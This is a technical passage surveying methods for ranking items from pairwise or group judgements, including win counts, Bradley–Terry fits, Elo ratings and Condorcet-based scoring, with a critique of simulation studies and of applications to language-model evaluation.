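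They also compared win counts with Spectral MLE, an algorithm that estimates Bradley–Terry strengths, in simulations where the task was to find the best 125 of 500 items. Both methods were always right when the probabilities followed the Bradley–Terry model or Thurstone's similar one. In another simulation, one added item always beat the top quarter and always lost to every other item. In others, the probabilities satisfied only strong transitivity, or came from two groups of judges with opposite preferences. Win counts still made no mistakes, while Spectral MLE often failed. Win counts also did better on three sets of real judgements by crowdworkers, who had to say, for instance, which of two piano notes was higher. The crowdworkers were wrong 17% to 40% of the time.

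The simulations are weaker evidence against ratings than they appear because they compared every pair equally often. On that schedule, an exact batch fit gives the same order as a win count, so the failures must come from the way Spectral MLE estimates the strengths. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) finds a similar weakness in another estimator, which runs a random walk that tends to move from losers to winners and ranks items by how often the walk visits them. This estimator can reverse the order of two items whose win rates differ by a fixed amount, even when the judge's probabilities depart from the Bradley–Terry model by an amount that shrinks like 1/√n. Two programs that both fit "Bradley–Terry" ratings can therefore rank the same items differently if the model is slightly wrong.

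### When the Bradley–Terry model holds

Win counts lose their guarantee on an uneven schedule, but a batch fit can keep one if its model is right. For a fixed set of items linked by comparisons, the fitted strengths approach the true ones as judgements accumulate. It is harder to prove that all the strengths are accurate at once when the number of items also grows. Whether they are depends critically on which pairs the judge compares, according to *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026). Simons and Yao proved in 1999 that they are for schedules that include every pair, and later work extended the proof to schedules that include a large share of pairs. For more general schedules, some of the known conditions are restrictive when a few items have far more comparisons than the rest, so the guarantees for ratings are weakest on the uneven schedules where ratings could improve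 most on win counts.

Elo's updates can also recover Bradley–Terry strengths, and *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) proves that they do so about as fast as the best known methods. But with a fixed K-factor the ratings keep changing, because each new result moves two of them. In *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems*, Cortez and Tossounian (2024) prove that the ratings converge to a stable distribution when pairs are drawn uniformly at random. For small K, the average distance between a rating and the true strength is at most a constant times √K, so halving that bound requires dividing K by four.

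Cortez and Tossounian report that even the average of the ratings over a long run usually differs from the true strengths, though this bias also disappears as K approaches zero. But with a smaller K, the ratings take longer to move away from their starting values.

### Elo when the model is wrong

Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley–Terry model by splitting each set of results at random into halves and fitting ratings to the first half. They then fitted the model to the second half, with and without the first-half ratings as extra predictors. If the model were true, the extra predictors could improve the fit only by chance, but on most of the data sets they improved it far more than chance would explain, so the test rejected the model. This test did not reject the model for the votes between language models, but a second test, with predictors that can represent preference cycles, did,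 with a p-value of 0.001.

That rejection does not show that Bradley–Terry ratings of language models are badly wrong, because the data contained about 1.5 million votes on 129 models, enough to detect a small departure from the model. A flexible system that can represent cycles fitted these votes hardly better than ordinary ratings did.

To explain why Elo can predict well even under a wrong model, Tang and colleagues treat it as online gradient descent, a procedure that corrects its estimates slightly after each observation. They measure the error of a prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. Always predicting 50% costs 0.693 per comparison. Elo's total error then has two parts:

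total error = error of the best fixed ratings + regret

The best fixed ratings are the ones a developer would choose after seeing every result. Regret is the extra error that Elo makes because it has to learn along the way. For N items and T comparisons, the average regret per comparison is at most

C √(N/T)

for some constant C, provided that the ratings stay within a fixed range and that the K-factor shrinks in proportion to √(N/t), where t is the number of comparisons so far. The bound holds for any sequence of results and any pairing. It does not require transitivity, independent judgements or items whose quality stays the same.

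Like Shah and Wainwright's theorem, this bound shows how fast the error shrinks as comparisons are added, but not how many comparisons to collect in practice. Tang and colleagues observed ratings within about 870 Elo points of zero, which makes the constant in the theorem they use about 21. Each item then needs almost 1,900 comparisons before the bound guarantees better predictions than always predicting 50%. The bound also doesn't cover the first part of the error, which stays large if no set of ratings fits the judge. It applies to predictions, which can be good on average even when two items are in the wrong order.

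The division into two parts explains when simple ratings should do better than more flexible systems. Tang and colleagues generated 100,000 comparisons from judges that were weakly or strongly transitive but did not follow the Bradley–Terry model. They compared Elo with a system that gives each item several numbers instead of one, and with a table of each pair's win rate. The table is the closest of the three to a per-pair majority vote, since it predicts each pair from that pair's results alone.

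With 1,000 items, most of the 499,500 possible pairs never met in the experiment. Elo did well because it had only 1,000 numbers to learn, while the flexible systems had high regret. With 100 items, each pair met about 20 times, so regret mattered less and the flexible systems could do better because they represented the judge more accurately. The share of pairs that each system put in the wrong order followed the same pattern as its prediction error. In a further experiment with 1,000 items, strengths drifted and items met opponents ranked close to them. Elo still predicted reasonably well, but the system with several numbers per item got much worse.

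This favours ratings over per-pair majorities when a limited number of judgements must cover many pairs. If a judge prefers the better of two items 55% of the time, a majority vote needs about 270 judgements of that pair to be right 95% of the time. A rating or a win count also uses the two items' results against the other items. With very many judgements per pair, that advantage shrinks, and a rating's assumptions become the larger source of error.

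### The effect of uneven pairing

Tang and colleagues also prove that under uniform pairing the fitted ratings and the win rates give the same order in the limit of unlimited data, whatever the judge's probabilities are. Their proof starts from the condition that each item's expected wins under the fit equal its actual wins. If every item meets the same mix of opponents, an item's expected win rate is

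f(θᵢ) = Σⱼ qⱼ × P(an item rated θᵢ beats an item rated θⱼ)

where θᵢ is the fitted log strength of item i and qⱼ is the share of item j in the mix. The function f is the same for every item and rises with the rating, so a higher win rate always means a higher rating. Some items may appear more often than others, as long as the mix of opponents stays the same. Under strong transitivity, the win-rate order is also the judge's order, so both methods recover it.

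Uneven pairing can break this even when the judge is strongly transitive. Tang and colleagues give an example with five items, numbered from best to worst. The table shows how often each item beats the others. It then gives the win rates when the judge compares every pair equally often, alongside the results when it compares only 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 4 with 5 and 3 with 5. Elo points are relative to item 5.

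| Item | vs 1 | vs 2 | vs 3 | vs 4 | vs 5 | Win rate, all pairs | Win rate, four pairs | Elo points, four pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 952 |
| 2 | 1% | – | 60% | 70% | 99% | 57.5% | 35.5% | 154 |
| 3 | 1% | 40% | – | 60% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 798 |
| 4 | 1% | 30% | 40% | – | 51% | 30.5% | 40.5% | 7 |
| 5 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 49% | – | 13% | 25% | 0 |

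With only four pairs, the batch fit rates item 3 well above item 2 and predicts that item 3 would win 98% of their comparisons, but the judge actually prefers item 2 in 60% of them. Item 3 was compared only with item 5, which it almost always beat. The fit connects item 2 to item 5 only through item 4, by multiplying the odds, and predicts that item 2 would beat item 5 just 71% of the time, when the true figure is 99%. Because the four pairs form a chain, the error can't be detected from the fit.

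More judgements of the same pairs would not help. Tang and colleagues simulated 10,000 comparisons on this schedule and estimated each rating's margin of error by resampling the results. The interval was 726 to 813 points for item 3 and 125 to 203 for item 2, so a developer would have been confident in the wrong order.

Win rates do worse on the example's uneven schedule. They tie item 3 with item 1 and also put item 4 above item 2. Majority votes on the four pairs make no mistakes, but they don't determine where item 3 belongs relative to items 1, 2 and 4. Comparing more of the pairs would fix this. Real records are often uneven in this way. In the votes between language models, the two opponents' ratings had a correlation of 0.37, so strong models met other strong models more often than they would by chance.

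### Winning every majority without coming first

Even on a balanced schedule, ratings can disagree with majorities. An item that beats every other item by majority is called a Condorcet winner. In the earlier example, X was the Condorcet winner, but Y had the most wins because it beat Z 5–0. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the same totals, in which three voters rank the items X, Y, Z and two rank them Y, Z, X. A batch fit puts Y about 53 Elo points ahead of X, although three of the five voters prefer X.

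Which item should come first depends on how the judge errs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the judge errs less often when two items are far apart in strength, so the fact that Y beat Z every time is evidence of Y's strength. If the judge is equally likely to err on every pair, the most probable ranking is the one that contradicts the fewest judgements. X then comes first, because the order X, Y, Z contradicts four of the 15 judgements and Y, X, Z contradicts five.

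Finding the ranking with the fewest contradictions is very slow for large sets of items, so Lanctot and colleagues approximate it with ratings. In their method, soft Condorcet optimisation, each judgement adds an error close to 0 if the ratings clearly agree with it and close to 1 if they clearly contradict it. In a Bradley–Terry fit, by contrast, the penalty for a contradicted judgement grows without limit as the ratings move apart. Lanctot and colleagues prove that raising the rating of a Condorcet winner, if there is one, always reduces the total error, so the best solution gives it the highest rating allowed.

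The theorem doesn't guarantee that a computer will find the best solution, because the error can have several low points. In tests on 12,680 sets of ranked votes, mostly from elections and sports, the method put the Condorcet winner first at least 92% of the time for groups of sets with up to 500 alternatives, but only 56% of the time for sets with more alternatives. Lanctot and colleagues also simulated games among 20 players of known skill. When at least 59% of the pairs had never met, soft Condorcet optimisation came closest to the true ranking. Elo was about as accurate when players met at random, but less accurate when they met opponents of similar skill.

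### The other items in the pool

Removing Z from the last example leaves only the vote between X and Y, which X wins by 3 to 2. Whether X or Y leads on win count therefore depends on whether Z is included, even though nobody ranks Z first. Per-pair majorities don't have this problem, since the vote between X and Y is the same whatever else is in the pool, but they can form cycles. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off. It reports that HELM, a set of language model benchmarks, originally ranked models by win rate. HELM's 2025 version for general capabilities switched to average scores, partly because win rates depend on which models are compared.

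Strong transitivity limits how the choice of opponents can affect the order of two items. If X does at least as well as Y against every possible opponent, then with enough judgements on a balanced schedule, no choice of opponents can put Y ahead. Adding or removing items can then reverse their order only through random error or through pairing that gives X and Y different opponents.

The dependence on other items also makes win rate harder to game by training on a benchmark's tasks. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on, and so win, to bring it to the top of a benchmark. The typical model on a 24-task benchmark would need 22 tasks under win rate and 12 under pairwise majority. A majority requires only half the tasks, while a high win rate requires beating many competitors on most of them.

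Random error gives developers another way to influence a ranking. If two models are equally good, each has an even chance of coming first. If the developer of one enters an identical copy, or clone, three equal models compete and that developer's chance rises to two thirds. Hays, Li and colleagues prove in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) that clones can help even when voters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. A clone gets its own set of votes, which gives the developer another chance to come first by luck. It also changes the opponents every other model faces, but the effect of this on any model's chance of winning shrinks at least as fast as 1/√s, where s is the number of votes per pair.

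In simulations based on data from Arena, a website where people vote between answers from anonymous models, some models rose substantially after their developers added one or a few clones. Hays and colleagues propose asking each developer to rank its own models. If the votes disagree with that ranking, all the models involved get the lowest of their scores, which removes most of the benefit of a clone that scores well by luck. Luck plays the same role when a developer generates many near-identical answers and keeps the one with the highest rating.

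### Assumptions by method

The table gives conditions under which each method has a guarantee. The results for Elo with a shrinking K-factor and for soft Condorcet optimisation apply to any record of judgements, while the others assume independent judgements. "The judge's order" means the order implied by the judge's probabilities, including any shared errors.

| Method | Condition on the judge | Condition on the schedule | Result with enough judgements |
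|---|---|---|---|
| Per-pair majority vote | Weak stochastic transitivity | Many judgements of every pair | The judge's order |
| Win rate | None | Every item meets the same mix of opponents | The order of average win rates, which may differ from the order by majorities |
| Win rate or batch fit | Strong stochastic transitivity | Every item meets the same mix of opponents | The judge's order |
| Batch fit | Bradley–Terry model | Comparisons link all the items | The judge's order and the distances between items |
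| Elo with a fixed K-factor | Bradley–Terry model | Pairs drawn uniformly at random | Ratings that keep moving near the true strengths, with an average error of order √K |
| Elo with a shrinking K-factor | None | None | Predictions about as accurate as those of the best fixed ratings, but no guarantee of the right order |
| Soft Condorcet optimisation | One item beats every other by majority | Every pair that includes that item | That item comes first, if the computer finds the best solution |

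## What simulations with known true rankings show

Most of these guarantees require "enough" judgements, and the proofs give only loose bounds on how many that is. Simulations help to estimate the number. A researcher gives each item a true value, generates judgements that contain errors, combines them and checks the result against the true values. The estimate depends partly on how the researcher models the judges' errors.

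### Label votes against comparisons scored with Elo

Narimanzadeh and colleagues ran the most direct test of Elo against majority voting, though their majority vote combines labels of single items, not pairwise judgements. They simulated 512 items, such as internet comments, whose true toxicity is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Items above 0 count as toxic. Each of 100 simulated raters perceives an item's toxicity with some error, which is the same every time that rater sees the item. Each rater also has a personal threshold above which they call an item toxic. By default, the errors and the thresholds each have a standard deviation of 0.5.

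For the label votes, three randomly chosen raters labelled each item and the majority decided, which took 1,536 judgements. For the comparisons, raters judged randomly drawn pairs and called two items equal if they perceived a difference below a cutoff. Every item started with an Elo rating of 0, and the average stayed at 0 because Elo updates only move points between items. The researchers labelled an item toxic if its final rating was positive. They scored both methods by F1, which combines the share of toxic items that a method finds with the share of its "toxic" labels that are correct.

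Comparisons had the clearest advantage when raters' thresholds varied widely. A label vote includes one perception error and the rater's personal threshold, while a comparison includes two perception errors and no threshold. At the default settings, the noise in both has a standard deviation of 0.71. Doubling the spread of the thresholds raises this to 1.12 for a label vote but doesn't change it for a comparison. At that spread, comparisons gave better labels than the same number of label votes, even when 13 raters labelled each item. The gap narrowed slightly as the number of votes per item rose.

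Comparisons had no such advantage under two other kinds of noise. When Narimanzadeh and colleagues varied the errors of perception, or replaced up to 90% of the raters with spammers who answered at random, the two methods did equally well with equal numbers of judgements. Comparisons did better only when they outnumbered label votes, by up to 12 to 1. The researchers regard equal numbers as the worst case for comparisons, because label votes gain less from extra judgements. But they kept the label votes at three per item in these two experiments, so the results don't show how much extra votes would have helped. They did add votes in the experiment with widely varying thresholds, but those conditions favoured comparisons.

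When raters could call items equal, accuracy improved as the cutoff for doing so rose to 0.8, because a tie pulls two ratings together and so carries information. Higher cutoffs reduced accuracy. With the default errors of perception, a rater with a cutoff of 0.8 would call about 39% of random pairs equal. A rater with a cutoff of 2 would call 79% equal, leaving few judgements that separate the items.

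The simulation also included a shared error. Half the items had a feature that should have been irrelevant, such as a detail in the author's profile photo, but lowered their perceived toxicity by 0.78 on average. Both methods called too few of these items toxic, but the bias was generally much smaller with Elo.

Much of that reduction probably comes from where the Elo method draws the line between toxic and not toxic. With unlimited judgements, label votes would miss about 28% of the items with the feature, those with true values between 0 and 0.78. The Elo method draws its line at the average perceived toxicity, which the feature lowers by 0.39, so it would miss only about 15%, those with true values between 0 and 0.39. But the lower line would also wrongly label about 15% of the items without the feature as toxic. The study's measure of bias covers only items with the feature, so it counts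 the improvement but not the new errors. The Elo ranking itself still places items with the feature too low compared with the rest.

### Why the gain cannot be credited to Elo

Narimanzadeh and colleagues replaced labels with comparisons and, at the same time, replaced majority votes with Elo ratings. They did not score the same comparisons in another way, such as by win count, so they could not measure the effect of Elo alone.

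With many comparisons per item, a win count would probably have done about as well, because the pairs were random, and under uniform pairing a win rate and a batch fit give the same order in the long run. The researchers also recommend running the Elo updates repeatedly through the whole record, in random order, until the ratings settle, which brings them close to a batch fit if the K-factor is small. Labelling an item toxic if it won more than half its comparisons should then give labels similar to those from the ratings. At equal budgets, however, each item had only about six comparisons, so by chance some items faced much stronger opponents than others. A rating could have corrected for part of that.

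### How the number of comparisons grows

Doubling the number of items roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so the work of comparing every pair grows quickly. In simulations with 2,048 to 32,768 items, Narimanzadeh and colleagues found that the number of random comparisons needed to reach a given F1 grew in proportion to N log N, where N is the number of items. When they divided the number of comparisons by N log N, the accuracy curves for different numbers of items coincided. By this rule, 2,000 items would need about 2.2 times as many comparisons as 1,000. They did not prove the rule, and it applies to dividing items into two groups, not to ranking them all.

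Narimanzadeh and colleagues also tested the rule on human judgements. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, read two Twitter conversations about climate change and chose the one with more disagreement. Two workers judged each of the 820 pairs among 41 conversations, giving 1,640 judgements. The researchers then tested how well random subsets of these judgements reproduced the labels from the full set. They plotted the results for 25, 30, 35 and 40 conversations, and the curves again lined up. From these curves they estimated that labelling 1,000 conversations with an F1 of 0.8 would take close to 16,000 comparisons, or about $3,200 at the 20 cents they paid for each.

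This test shows how quickly the Elo ratings settle, but not whether they are right, because the benchmark was the Elo ratings from all 1,640 judgements. If workers mistook long conversations for heated ones, the benchmark would contain the same mistake. The range of sizes is also too narrow to confirm the logarithmic factor. From 25 to 40 items, log N grows by only 15%, so growth in proportion to N would look much the same. The researchers also didn't collect label votes on the conversations, so there is no label-vote figure to compare with the 16,000 comparisons.

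### The same question with different pairing and scoring

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, kept the question fixed and varied the choice of pairs and the scoring. They simulated 100 items whose true values had a mean of 1000 and a standard deviation of 200. The judge could declare a tie, with a probability of one third for equal items and less for items further apart. They evaluated each method by the correlation between its estimates and the true values. This measure rewards correct distances as well as correct order, so a method that ordered the items perfectly but spaced them evenly would score about 0.98 instead of 1.

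The simulations tested win counts and Elo ratings on both random pairs and a round robin, which compares each of the 4,950 pairs once, but fitted the Bradley–Terry model only to random pairs. They also tested Swiss pairing, an adaptive method from chess tournaments in which each round matches items with similar scores so far. In one version, half the comparisons were random and the rest used Swiss pairing.

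Their own method, Swiss InfoGain, favours comparisons with uncertain results. If the current ratings give one item a probability p of beating another, the method values that comparison at

p(1 − p)

This is a simple proxy for the information the result would provide. It is highest when p is 1/2 and close to zero when one item is almost sure to win. But it measures uncertainty about the next result, not about the ratings. Two items with equal ratings get the same priority whether the judge has compared each of them 50 times or never.

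The table shows which method did best at each budget, according to Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos.

| Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|
| About 550 | Swiss InfoGain and plain Swiss pairing beat the batch fit. Win counts on random pairs, Elo on random pairs, and random pairs followed by Swiss pairing did worse than the batch fit. |
| 4,950 | Win counts and Elo on a round robin reached a correlation of about 0.96, slightly below Swiss InfoGain. |
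| More than 15,000 | Round-robin win counts clearly beat Swiss InfoGain. |
| More than 17,500 | The batch fit on random pairs also beat Swiss InfoGain. |
| 20,000 | The batch fit matched round-robin win counts. |

The round robin provides the fairest comparison between Elo and win counts because both methods used the same schedule, and they performed about equally well. At large budgets, round-robin win counts beat the batch fit, but that advantage must come from the schedule rather than from counting, since a batch fit to the same round robin would have given the same order as the win counts.

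At about 550 comparisons, the scoring method may matter more. Each item then has about 11 comparisons, and the average value of 11 random opponents varies from item to item with a standard deviation of about 60 points. Unlike a win count, a batch fit can correct for this variation. According to the published pseudo-code, the fit in this study starts with all strengths equal and stops after 20 small steps, which at this budget cover less than half the distance to the best fit, by a rough calculation. The first step gives each item a score proportional to its wins minus its losses, and later steps adjust for its opponents, so the method falls somewhere between a win count and a full batch fit.

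The number of comparisons Swiss InfoGain used is also uncertain. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos report around 550 in one experiment and an average of "fewer than 2500" in the other. They calculate that the method needs 86% fewer comparisons than the batch fit, which matches 2,500 against 17,500. If 2,500 is right for both experiments, Swiss InfoGain used about half as many comparisons as the round robin, rather than a ninth, and its win at the smallest budget was not based on an equal number of comparisons. The pseudo-code doesn't settle the number because it gives no cutoff for discarding uninformative pairs.

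It is also unclear how often the simulated judge erred. The printed formula for the chance that the better item wins, leaving ties aside, is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/400))

The standard Elo formula uses 10 instead of e. The paper's stated probabilities are closer to that formula but don't match it exactly.

| Gap in points | Printed formula | Standard Elo formula | Stated in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
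| 100 | 56% | 64% | 64% |
| 200 | 62% | 76% | 72% |
| 400 | 73% | 91% | About 90% |

At a 200-point gap, a judge who is right 62% of the time needs four to five times as many judgements as one who is right 76% of the time to give the same confidence in the order. The number of judgements at which one method overtakes another could shift by a similar factor.

The pseudo-code contains a more serious discrepancy. It draws results from the printed formula for Elo on random pairs, but for the other five procedures it sets out, it refers to a version without the division by 400. On this scale, that version would make the better item almost certain to win even with a 10-point gap. If the program followed the pseudo-code literally, the simulated judge was far noisier for Elo on random pairs than for the other procedures. The comparison between Elo and win counts on random pairs is therefore weak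 evidence, and none of the crossover points is a safe guide to how many judgements a developer should buy.

### When similar items meet more often

Win counts can mislead when strong items meet mostly strong opponents, as they do under Swiss pairing. *Ranking and Selection from Pairwise Comparisons* (2021) tested seven scoring methods in simulations with 100 players and between 1,000 and 100,000 games. It measured accuracy by Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. When players met at random, win counts did reasonably well and the other methods were almost equally accurate. When players of similar ability met more often, win counts failed badly. A penalty for extreme values made the batch fit modestly more accurate in this setting.

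*Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) simulated comparisons between texts, scored the texts with Elo and batch fits, and found that rank correlation with the true ranking generally improved as comparisons were added. It inferred some of the comparisons from rankings of several texts. These gave worse results than the same number of direct comparisons, but appeared to be much cheaper for the accuracy they provided.

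### Win counts with a very noisy judge

When the schedule is balanced and the judge is barely better than chance, counting wins can come close to the best possible method. Procaccia, Reddi and Shah (2012) studied this case in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives*, after discussions with the inventors of EteRNA, an online game in which players design RNA molecules. A laboratory can make only a few of the designs, so the shortlist needs to include the best one, but the order of the rest doesn't matter.

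Procaccia and colleagues modelled a judge that compares every pair equally often and is right with the same probability p each time, however far apart the two items are. They proved that if p is close enough to 1/2, the items with the most wins form the shortlist most likely to include the best item, and also the shortlist most likely to match the true top group exactly.

Each judgement that a ranking contradicts multiplies the probability of the observed judgements under that ranking by (1 − p)/p. When p is close to 1/2, this factor is close to 1, so the probability falls almost linearly with the number of contradictions. To find the chance that A is the best item, one adds up the probabilities for all rankings that put A first. Half of those rankings put B above C and half put C above B, so the judgements between B and C add the same total whichever way they went. The same is true of every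 pair that doesn't include A, so only A's own results affect the sum, through its number of wins.

The proof applies to almost no realistic judge. For ten items with ten judgements per pair, it requires p to be within about 10⁻¹³⁶ of 1/2. Procaccia and colleagues therefore ran simulations with less extreme noise, averaging 10,000 runs for each result. In one, ten voters each ranked ten items, with p set at 0.55. Ranking by wins did almost as well as the optimal method, which is much harder to compute, and far better than the other methods. When p was 0.6, its lead over the others was smaller because most methods did well.

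Separate judgements of each pair gave similar results. With ten items, ten judgements per pair and p = 0.55, win counts found the best item more often than two methods related to majority voting. The first takes a majority vote on each pair and counts the pairs each item wins, which discards the margin of each vote. The second searches for the ranking that contradicts the fewest judgements.

The second method does worse because the most probable ranking may not begin with the item most likely to be best. In the earlier example, X beat Y and Z by 3 to 2 each, and Y beat Z by 5 to 0. The order X, Y, Z contradicts the fewest judgements. But if the judge is right 55% of the time on every pair, and all orders were equally likely beforehand, Y has a 44% chance of being the best item and X has a 40% chance, because two fairly probable orders begin with Y and only one begins with X. If the judge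 is right 70% of the time, X leads by 62% to 37%. X overtakes Y at an accuracy of about 59%, so a developer who wants the best item needs some idea of how accurate the judge is.

### What simulated judges leave out

Each simulation assumes a pattern of judging errors that favours some methods. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos describe a judge who errs less often when items are far apart, following the same kind of formula that Elo and the batch fit assume. Procaccia and colleagues use a judge who is as likely to confuse the best item with the worst as with the second best. Real judgements may follow neither pattern. Shah and Wainwright cite studies from 1959 to 1997 in which the Bradley–Terry model and related models fitted real comparisons poorly.

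Simulated errors are also mostly independent, so accuracy keeps rising as judgements accumulate. In Narimanzadeh and colleagues' model, each rater's perceptions are fixed, so asking the same rater to compare the same pair again would add nothing. Errors average out only because different raters make different errors. A language model that repeats the same mistake is more like one of these raters than the whole group of 100. Apart from the test of rater bias, these simulations contain no shared error that could cap accuracy.

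The simulations also simplify ties. Both studies that allow ties make them more common between items of similar value, but the human votes in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* hardly followed that pattern.

The spread of the items may also be unrealistically wide. Among 100 values drawn from the normal distribution that Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos used, the highest exceeds the second highest by about 72 points on average. Several answers that one model writes to the same request may be much closer in quality. If the gap were 18 points, separating the top two would take about 16 times as many judgements.

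## Ratings kept across rounds and comparisons in small groups

Comparing every pair in a large pool takes too many judgements, and a judge can't reliably read the whole pool at once. A developer can instead show the judge a small group at a time, convert each answer into pairwise results, and use those results to update each item's rating, which carries over from round to round.

### From a group to pairs

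Every item starts with the same rating. The developer draws a group of, say, ten items, and the judge ranks them or names the best. A program turns the answer into wins and losses and adjusts the ten ratings. The developer keeps drawing new groups until each item has appeared often enough. The groups must overlap to put all the items on a common scale, and they usually do if drawn at random. After three rounds, each of 1,000 items has shared a group with about 27 others.

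If the judge names only the best item in a group, that item counts as beating each of the others, as in *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Do not Repeat the Moves* (2024), so a group of ten gives nine pairs. Ranking the top m of k items gives m(2k − m − 1)/2 pairs, according to *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019). Ranking the top three of ten gives 24 pairs, and ranking all ten gives 45.

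This conversion assumes that the judge's preference between two items doesn't depend on what else is in the group. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023) traces the assumption to an axiom that R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to rankings, satisfies it. In this model, the judge picks the best item with probability proportional to its strength, then picks the best of the rest in the same way, and so on:

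P(A first, B second, C third) = A/(A+B+C) × B/(B+C)

*Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) notes that any two items in such a ranking follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so a batch fit can combine pairs taken from groups with single comparisons. A language model judge may break this assumption, for instance if it favours a mediocre summary more when a very poor one is beside it.

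### Why 45 pairs are not 45 judgements

A ranking that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C, so the third pair adds no information. Ten items can be ranked in about 3.6 million ways, so a ranking of them carries no more information than 22 yes-or-no answers. A single mistake can also make several results wrong. If the judge misreads the best of ten summaries and puts it last, all nine of its comparisons are wrong.

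Under the Plackett–Luce model, pairs from one ranking are independent if they share no items. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) splits rankings into such pairs for a statistical test that needs independent data. A ranking of ten items gives only five such pairs.

A developer who only wants ratings can keep the other 40 pairs. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) finds that when the judge ranks the whole group, treating all the pairs as independent gives error bounds similar to those from fitting the rankings directly. But because the pairs are not actually independent, margins of error come out too narrow if the calculation treats 45 pairs as 45 separate judgements. Resampling whole rankings instead of single pairs avoids this.

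Elo ratings need more care when a judge ranks a group, because every pair in the ranking changes them. Suppose a judge ranks ten items that start with equal ratings, K is 32, and the program calculates all 45 updates from those starting ratings. The first-placed item then gains 144 points from a single answer, compared with 16 for winning an ordinary comparison. Dividing K by nine would bring the largest change back to 16.

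### Using adjacent pairs only

Another way to avoid overcounting is to keep only the adjacent pairs (first against second, second against third, and so on). A group of ten gives nine of these, which together contain the whole ranking, but a rating system doesn't reconstruct the ranking from them. Every item from second to ninth place has one win and one loss, so if all ten ratings start equal, the first item gains 16 points, the last loses 16, and the other eight don't change.

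In later rounds, the neighbours' ratings supply some of the missing information. Suppose an item rated 1000 finishes just below one rated 1100 and just above one rated 1050. It loses 11.5 points to the first and gains 18.3 from the second, so its rating rises by about 7.

Using only adjacent pairs also distorts the distances between items. *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* (Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues) identifies which ways of breaking a ranking into pairs give consistent estimates, which approach the true strengths as rankings accumulate. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) restates the condition: a method that pairs a position with any lower position must pair it with every lower position. Using all the pairs satisfies this condition, as does pairing the best item with each of the others, but using only adjacent pairs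 does not.

The trouble is that two items form a pair only when the judge has put them next to each other, which leaves out many of the clearest wins. Suppose A and B have strengths a and b, and the items ranked below both have a total strength of r. Under the Plackett–Luce model, if A and B are adjacent, the odds that A is the upper one are

(a + r) / (b + r)

instead of a/b. With strengths of 4 and 2 and an r of 4, the odds fall from 2 to 1.33. For three items with strengths of 4, 2 and 1, a batch fit to adjacent pairs settles at about 2.9, 1.8 and 1. The order is still right, but the gap between the first and last shrinks from 241 Elo points to 187, however many rankings the judge provides.

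### A study that ranked responses in groups of ten

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) used adjacent pairs in an experiment with 1,174 adults in Argentina. Participants answered an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem, some with an AI assistant and some without. The main scores came from a language model that graded each response against a detailed rubric. To check whether the findings depended on that method, the team asked an independent researcher, Santiago Afonso, to grade the responses in other ways, including with Elo ratings. Afonso did not know who had used the assistant or how educated each participant was.

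For the Elo ratings, a language model ranked groups of ten responses to the same version of the task, without ties. The ranking gave more weight to content than to writing. Afonso kept the nine adjacent pairs from each group, which the paper calls a "conservative" choice, and balanced the groups so that each response was in about 20 comparisons. Every response started at 1000 points, K was 32, and the ratings changed after each comparison. The task had three versions, each with its own ratings, so the researchers standardised the ratings within each version before combining them.

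A response appears in 1.8 adjacent pairs per group on average, so it needs about 11 groups to reach 20 comparisons. By this calculation, the whole exercise took roughly 1,300 rankings. Comparing every pair of responses within each version would have taken more than 200,000 judgements.

The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.934 with the researchers' main scores, about the same as Afonso's two rubric-based methods (0.939 and 0.926). But their ordinary correlation, which also depends on the distances between scores, was only 0.784, compared with 0.936 and 0.928 for the rubric methods. Cruces and colleagues attribute the difference to the Elo scale, which has no upper or lower limit, unlike the 0–10 scale of the main scores. Using only adjacent pairs from each ranking may also have contributed. Refitting the same rankings with all their pairs would help separate the two explanations.

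The study's main finding, that the assistant narrowed the gap between more and less educated participants, held when the method changed. This check is less direct evidence that the ratings are accurate, because it compares one AI judge's output with another's, and both could share an error. However, the main scores correlated at 0.951 with the average of two human graders on a sample of 117 responses. The responses also varied widely in quality, which makes them easier to rank than ten similar answers from one model.

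### What group rankings save

*Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* ranked texts in groups of ten and used all 45 pairs from each ranking. In its simulations of 1,000 texts, three rounds of group rankings took 300 calls to the judge. The study counted each call as five ordinary comparisons because it contains more text, for a total of 1,500. The resulting ratings had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the true values. Ratings from 24 rounds of ordinary comparisons, 12,000 in total, reached 0.92.

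The batch fit beat Elo in every simulated setting, by the widest margin when the pairs came from group rankings. A test with GPT-5-nano as the judge gave similar results. The task was to identify biased sentences among 3,673 from news articles, which experts had already labelled. Using group rankings instead of ordinary comparisons lowered the F1 score only slightly with a batch fit, from 0.790 to 0.784, but with Elo it fell from 0.788 to 0.761.

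### Counting positions instead of pairs

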